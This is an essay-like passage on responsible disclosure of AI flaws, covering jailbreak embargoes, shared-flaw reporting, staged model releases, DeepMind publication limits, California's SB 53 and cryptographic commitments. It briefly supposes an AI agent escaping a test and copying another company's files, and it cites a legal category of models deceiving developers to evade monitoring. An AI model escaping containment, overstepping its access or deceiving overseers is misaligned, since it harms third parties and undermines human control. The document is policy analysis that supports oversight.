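Deadlines for publishing a flaw are harder to set when several companies' models share it. If four companies' models have the same weakness, one may block the prompt within a day while another needs months. The finder must then choose between publishing early, which exposes the slowest company's users, and keeping the flaw from the public until that company is ready. Companies that packaged PHP faced a similar problem, but they could all distribute the same patch, whereas AI developers may each need a different defense.

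A flaw in an AI model may have no complete fix. A company can train the model to refuse a known jailbreak or add a filter, but a reworded version may still work. Researchers who wait for a complete repair before publishing may therefore never publish. An embargo of set length is more sensible, because it gives the company time to block the known version and reduce the jailbreak's success rate, and then lets others check the result.

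AI companies that run a model only on their own machines have an advantage over software vendors. They can install a new filter for everyone at once, so slow updates by users don't create a patch gap. A downloaded model is more like the MIFARE Classic card, because its maker can release a better version but can't change the copies already in use.

Publishing a jailbreak differs from publishing a technical description of a bug because the prompt may be the whole exploit, and anyone can paste it into a chat window. This is a strong reason to withhold the exact wording while a company works on a defense, but a researcher can still publish the type of attack, the models affected and how often it worked. Businesses that build on a model need this information to decide how far to rely on its safeguards.

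### One report for several companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, proposed ways to handle flaws that several companies share. It called for standard report forms, agreed rules for testers, wider safe harbors and coordination centers, according to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. The centers would label each report and send it to organizations that had subscribed to the label. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

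FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. To design it, Longpre and colleagues studied 12 existing reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The number of fields in the reporting systems ranged from seven on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 at MITRE.

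Their comparison also covers publication and confidentiality. These are the results for three large developers:

| Reporting channel | Allows anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure | Coordinates with other organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's bounty, through Bugcrowd | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | No | No | No |

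Somebody who reports harmful output through OpenAI's content form is less likely to see the problem made public than somebody who reports a conventional security flaw through a bounty channel. Even when disclosure is allowed, it may not happen. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

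A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because sending the evidence could itself be illegal. Otherwise the person fills in six required fields and any optional ones that seem useful. The system then produces a file that both people and software can read, and suggests which developers, government agencies and public databases should receive it.

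The person who found the flaw can download the file without sending it to anyone, or submit it once to several chosen recipients. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids the kind of collection that security specialists feared under the EU's reporting rules. Sending a report widely still raises the risk of a leak, as with the advance copies of PHP's patch. That risk may be worth taking to warn every maker affected by a jailbreak that works on many models, but a flaw in a single company's product needs fewer recipients.

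The evidence for FLARE-AI so far comes from people who tried early versions. Security researchers used them to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more options for answering "unknown". Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the system increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Several organizations have promised to connect to it, but a shared form doesn't oblige a developer to fix a flaw, tell its users or let the finder keep their account.

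## AI developers that withhold their own findings

Outsiders usually see only how a finished model behaves when they use it through an ordinary account. Its developer also sees earlier versions, internal test results and records of anything that goes wrong. The developer can withhold the model, the method behind a harmful result, the result itself, or the fact that an incident happened. The case for secrecy is different for each, because publishing or withholding each one puts different people at risk.

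### How far the software comparison holds

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of a language model and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term it took from computer security. Critics used arguments from the same field, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that lessons from software might not apply to AI.

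They asked how publication helps each side. It helps attackers who could not have discovered the knowledge themselves but are skilled enough to use it, a group they placed in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Ready-made code widens this zone to include unskilled people. Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and draws more people into working on a defense, provided that a defense exists and they can distribute it easily.

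Software does well on this test, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about how easily patches spread, since many of the servers Rescorla tracked stayed unpatched. But their main point was that when AI is misused to exploit people's habits, there may be nothing to patch. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

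Researchers often say that withholding a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to disregard this and ask what rule the whole field should follow, which is open to dispute. Their approach makes sense if the field can agree on a rule, but if a competitor will publish regardless, withholding a paper only delays the findings until the competitor releases them.

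Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, were more favorable to openness. They conceded that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they objected to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and leads to weaker designs over time. They favored coordinated disclosure of flaws.

The history of anonymized data shows that defenders can benefit from learning about a flaw that has no fix, provided they can stop relying on whatever has it. Warnings had little effect on organizations that published "anonymized" records, such as Netflix viewing histories, until researchers showed that they could identify the people in them. Nobody has found a perfect way to anonymize data, but organizations now seem less willing to publish records that would do damage if someone identified the people in them. West Virginia likewise stopped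 using the Voatz app, but it is much harder for people to stop relying on the sound of a familiar voice.

Hall and colleagues also pointed out that the numerical measures developers use to judge AI systems are easier to game when everyone knows them, a problem with no good parallel in security research. For example, publishing a safety test's exact questions could let someone train a model to pass the test without making the model safer. This is a reason to keep the questions private, but not a reason to withhold the scores.

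The table applies three questions from the software cases to each thing a developer may withhold.

| What the developer withholds | Is there a fix? | Would others find it? | Who needs to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | For the software bugs it can exploit, but often not for fraud or fake news | Yes, once a competitor builds a similar model | Defenders first, then other users |
| A method | For a software exploit, but perhaps not for a weapon | Often for software, less certain for weapons | Whoever can repair the flaw or check the test |
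| A result | The developer can improve the model, and customers can rely on it less | Only people with enough access to repeat the test | Customers, regulators and the public |
| News of an incident | The developer can change its controls, and victims can secure their systems | The victim may notice a break-in without learning its cause | Victims at once, then other developers and the public |

### A model: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

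In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model that writes realistic paragraphs of text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the company feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the smallest version in February and larger ones over the following months. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out on November 5, according to Synced (2019).

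At that point OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that a motivated group could build such a model on its own. Two master's students at Brown University had already published their own version to show this. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked, because a model that was fairly harmless from the start would also have led to little visible misuse.

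An embargo on a software flaw gives the vendor time to write a patch, but no patch could stop the public from believing a convincing text. OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse with outside partners. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

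In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the aim was to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It had also found a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

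Project Glasswing fits what Swire called information sharing with chosen defenders. By June its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The value of the head start depends on how long competitors need to catch up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. In August, four months after the Glasswing announcement, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The new model found 84.5 percent of the flaws in a test called CyberGym, more than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good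 at hacking* (2026). CyberGym uses known flaws, so a high score doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos at finding and exploiting new ones, but it suggests that the head start lasted months rather than years.

Z.ai kept the model's weights, the file people need to run it themselves, private for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. It then released the weights to everyone. Baptista and Chen reported its argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model. Z.ai also can't take the weights back if the testing missed something.

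Z.ai had a point about who benefited from Glasswing, since large software companies have engineers to work on what the model finds and many volunteers don't. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations and let maintainers apply for access. In October it opened a wider program for security professionals, with three levels of access. But the case for denying ordinary users access to a model weakens once attackers can download a comparable one.

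### A method: exploits and weapons tests

Anthropic followed ordinary coordinated disclosure for bugs that Mythos had found, publishing technical details only after a patch existed. In some cases, these details included how the model had exploited the bugs.

Tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon are different. Suppose biologists ask a model 200 questions about dangerous viruses, and it gives expert-level help with 40 of them. The developer can publish the 20 percent figure to inform governments and customers of the risk, but publishing the questions and answers might teach someone to make a weapon, and blocking such answers in its own model wouldn't undo that. Shevlane and Dafoe gave a similar example, research into making a virus for which no vaccine exists, where publication does little to help defenders. A developer may have good reason never to publish such a method.

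Hall and colleagues compared fears about misuse to the old dispute over encrypted messaging, which protects dissidents as well as criminals. They said the comparison was limited, and it is especially weak here because instructions for a weapon protect hardly anyone.

Even so, a developer should first ask whether the information is already easy to find. California put this question into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). The act counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a possible catastrophic risk, but it excludes the risk from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

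When a developer keeps its test method secret, even for good reason, readers can't tell what the result means. A score of 20 percent is alarming if most specialists would fail the questions, and much less so if the answers are in a textbook. A developer could also truthfully report a reassuring score from a test that was too weak to find the danger. Someone outside the company therefore needs to see the method, though the developer need not publish it.

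### A result: Google DeepMind's papers

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said DeepMind had held back research showing that Google's own models performed worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

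Google has a fair reason to keep some of its methods for building models secret. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, in 2017, and competitors built products on it. One current DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. But Google's reason is to protect its business, as the record companies wanted to do in 2001, and has nothing to do with attackers.

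The concern about helping attackers doesn't apply to a finding that a company's own model performs badly. An attacker gains little from learning that Gemini, Google's family of models, scored lower on a test, while a customer choosing a model would want to know. Hall and colleagues argued that a trustworthy system should come with a clear account of what it does not guarantee, which a company omits if it publishes only its good results.

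Under coordinated disclosure, if DeepMind finds a weakness in OpenAI's model that could help attackers, it should tell OpenAI at once and publish later. If DeepMind did tell OpenAI privately, OpenAI could have protected its users without a published paper. DeepMind had an understandable reason to hesitate, because a paper about a competitor's flaws can look like an attack. Hobbs had the same problem in 1851, when he was picking other firms' locks while selling his own. But few people are better equipped to find flaws in a large model than the employees of another AI company. If every company withholds its findings about competitors, the public loses some of the best available testing.

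The accusations are hard to check because outsiders can't read an unpublished paper to judge whether managers suppressed it or just thought it was weak. Some of the scientists had also left the company, and any of them may have been annoyed about a rejected paper.

Tighter rules may also have led staff to leave Google. Hurd of Zeki, which analyzed where AI researchers moved, noted that DeepMind's growing difficulty in keeping staff coincided with the new rules (Fortune, 2026). The timing is weak evidence that the rules drove people away, and a quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which was itself restricting access to its most capable models.

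### News of an incident

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, breaks out of a test and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the developer finds out a week later from its own records.

A developer whose AI agent escapes a test and breaks into someone else's server has some reason to wait before telling the public. The developer may not yet know how the agent got out or whether it entered other systems, and an early announcement could reveal a weakness that is still open. These reasons justify a short delay, but the developer should still tell the server's owner, who may need to change passwords and check what the agent took. The owner might notice the break-in without help but probably could not tell that an AI test had caused it. Other developers also need to hear about the escape, because their tests may have the same weakness.

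SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
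- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in in the example would therefore usually count only if the agent had deceived its developer in the way described in the last item. Copying a company's files, even valuable ones, would not be enough.

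Even a reportable incident may stay out of public view, because AGORA's text exempts the reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. An incident early in one year might not appear in a summary until the next year, and the summary would not name the developer. The reporting rules also don't require the developer to tell the server's owner, although other laws or contracts might.

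Confidential reports still have some value, because the office may pass them on to other agencies and a developer may admit more to the state than to competitors and customers. However, victims can't use a confidential report to protect themselves. For software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to meeting that need because it requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

### Outside evaluators and timed delays

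An evaluator with full access to a dangerous test can tell the public whether its results are sound without publishing the test. This is the most direct answer to the problem with weapons tests, but it works only if the evaluator is free to report bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that outside auditors might fear losing early access to a model if they shared unflattering results. It recommended that a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release. Bug bounties with permanent confidentiality agreements create a similar problem.

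SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to state how much they involved them in assessing each new model, but it doesn't set a minimum level of involvement. Models that anyone can download are easier to check. For example, an evaluator can run GLM-5.2 without a Z.ai account.

Delaying publication is simpler than finding an evaluator everyone trusts, but it helps only if somebody uses the time to make users safer. Glasswing's partners were using it to repair software. DeepMind's six-month delay reportedly served to keep competitors from benefiting, which does not improve users' security. The withheld material also needs good protection against leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

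### Commitments to undisclosed bugs

A company that says it has found thousands of bugs but keeps them secret is asking the public to take its word. Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page report on Mythos contained no count of zero-days, no list of them and no rate of false alarms. Anthropic (2026) has since put much of this on a public dashboard, along with a cryptographic commitment for each finding the company has reported or plans to report.

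A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the text, or to find a second text that gives the same string. Anthropic uses the function SHA-3-512 and reveals each finding in stages:

1. It publishes the hash of the details, with a date.
2. After reporting the bug to the maintainer, it adds the date of discovery and ratings of how serious the bug is.
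3. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the project and the type of bug. Anyone can then compute the hash of the published details and compare it with the original.

The commitment prevents Anthropic from secretly rewriting a finding later, but it doesn't prove that the bug is real. A dishonest company could commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's list makes this easier to detect, because withdrawn entries stay visible and are labeled.

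The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says a date may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To check a date, a reader would need an independent copy of the page from that time.

A commitment can also leak information if its text is too predictable. Suppose a company committed only to a project's name and one of 30 bug types. With 680 projects there would be 20,400 combinations, and a computer could hash all of them in well under a second. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents this.

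The dashboard also shows that by November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12 percent. Many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Security firms that Anthropic hired had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the remaining bugs were already known, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Publishing a hash may establish when Anthropic knew about those bugs, but it leaves maintainers, the only people who can write a patch, unaware of them. Sending everything at once could overwhelm volunteers, so the company needs more people to prepare reports or better ways to share the work of fixing bugs.

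### Redactions with stated reasons

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact what is necessary to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or their trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

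A disclosed omission is better than one readers never notice. If a developer writes that, for public safety, it removed the questions from a biological test, readers know the test exists and can ask whether an outsider has checked it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The redaction rule lets developers remove text to protect trade secrets as well as public safety, so a company may hide something because it would help a competitor. The developer also makes the first decision about what to remove, and the rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted and complete versions. A legislature could require the developer to publish a hash of the complete document and let an independent auditor read it. The auditor could judge whether each redaction was necessary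 and use the hash to confirm years later that nobody had altered the text.
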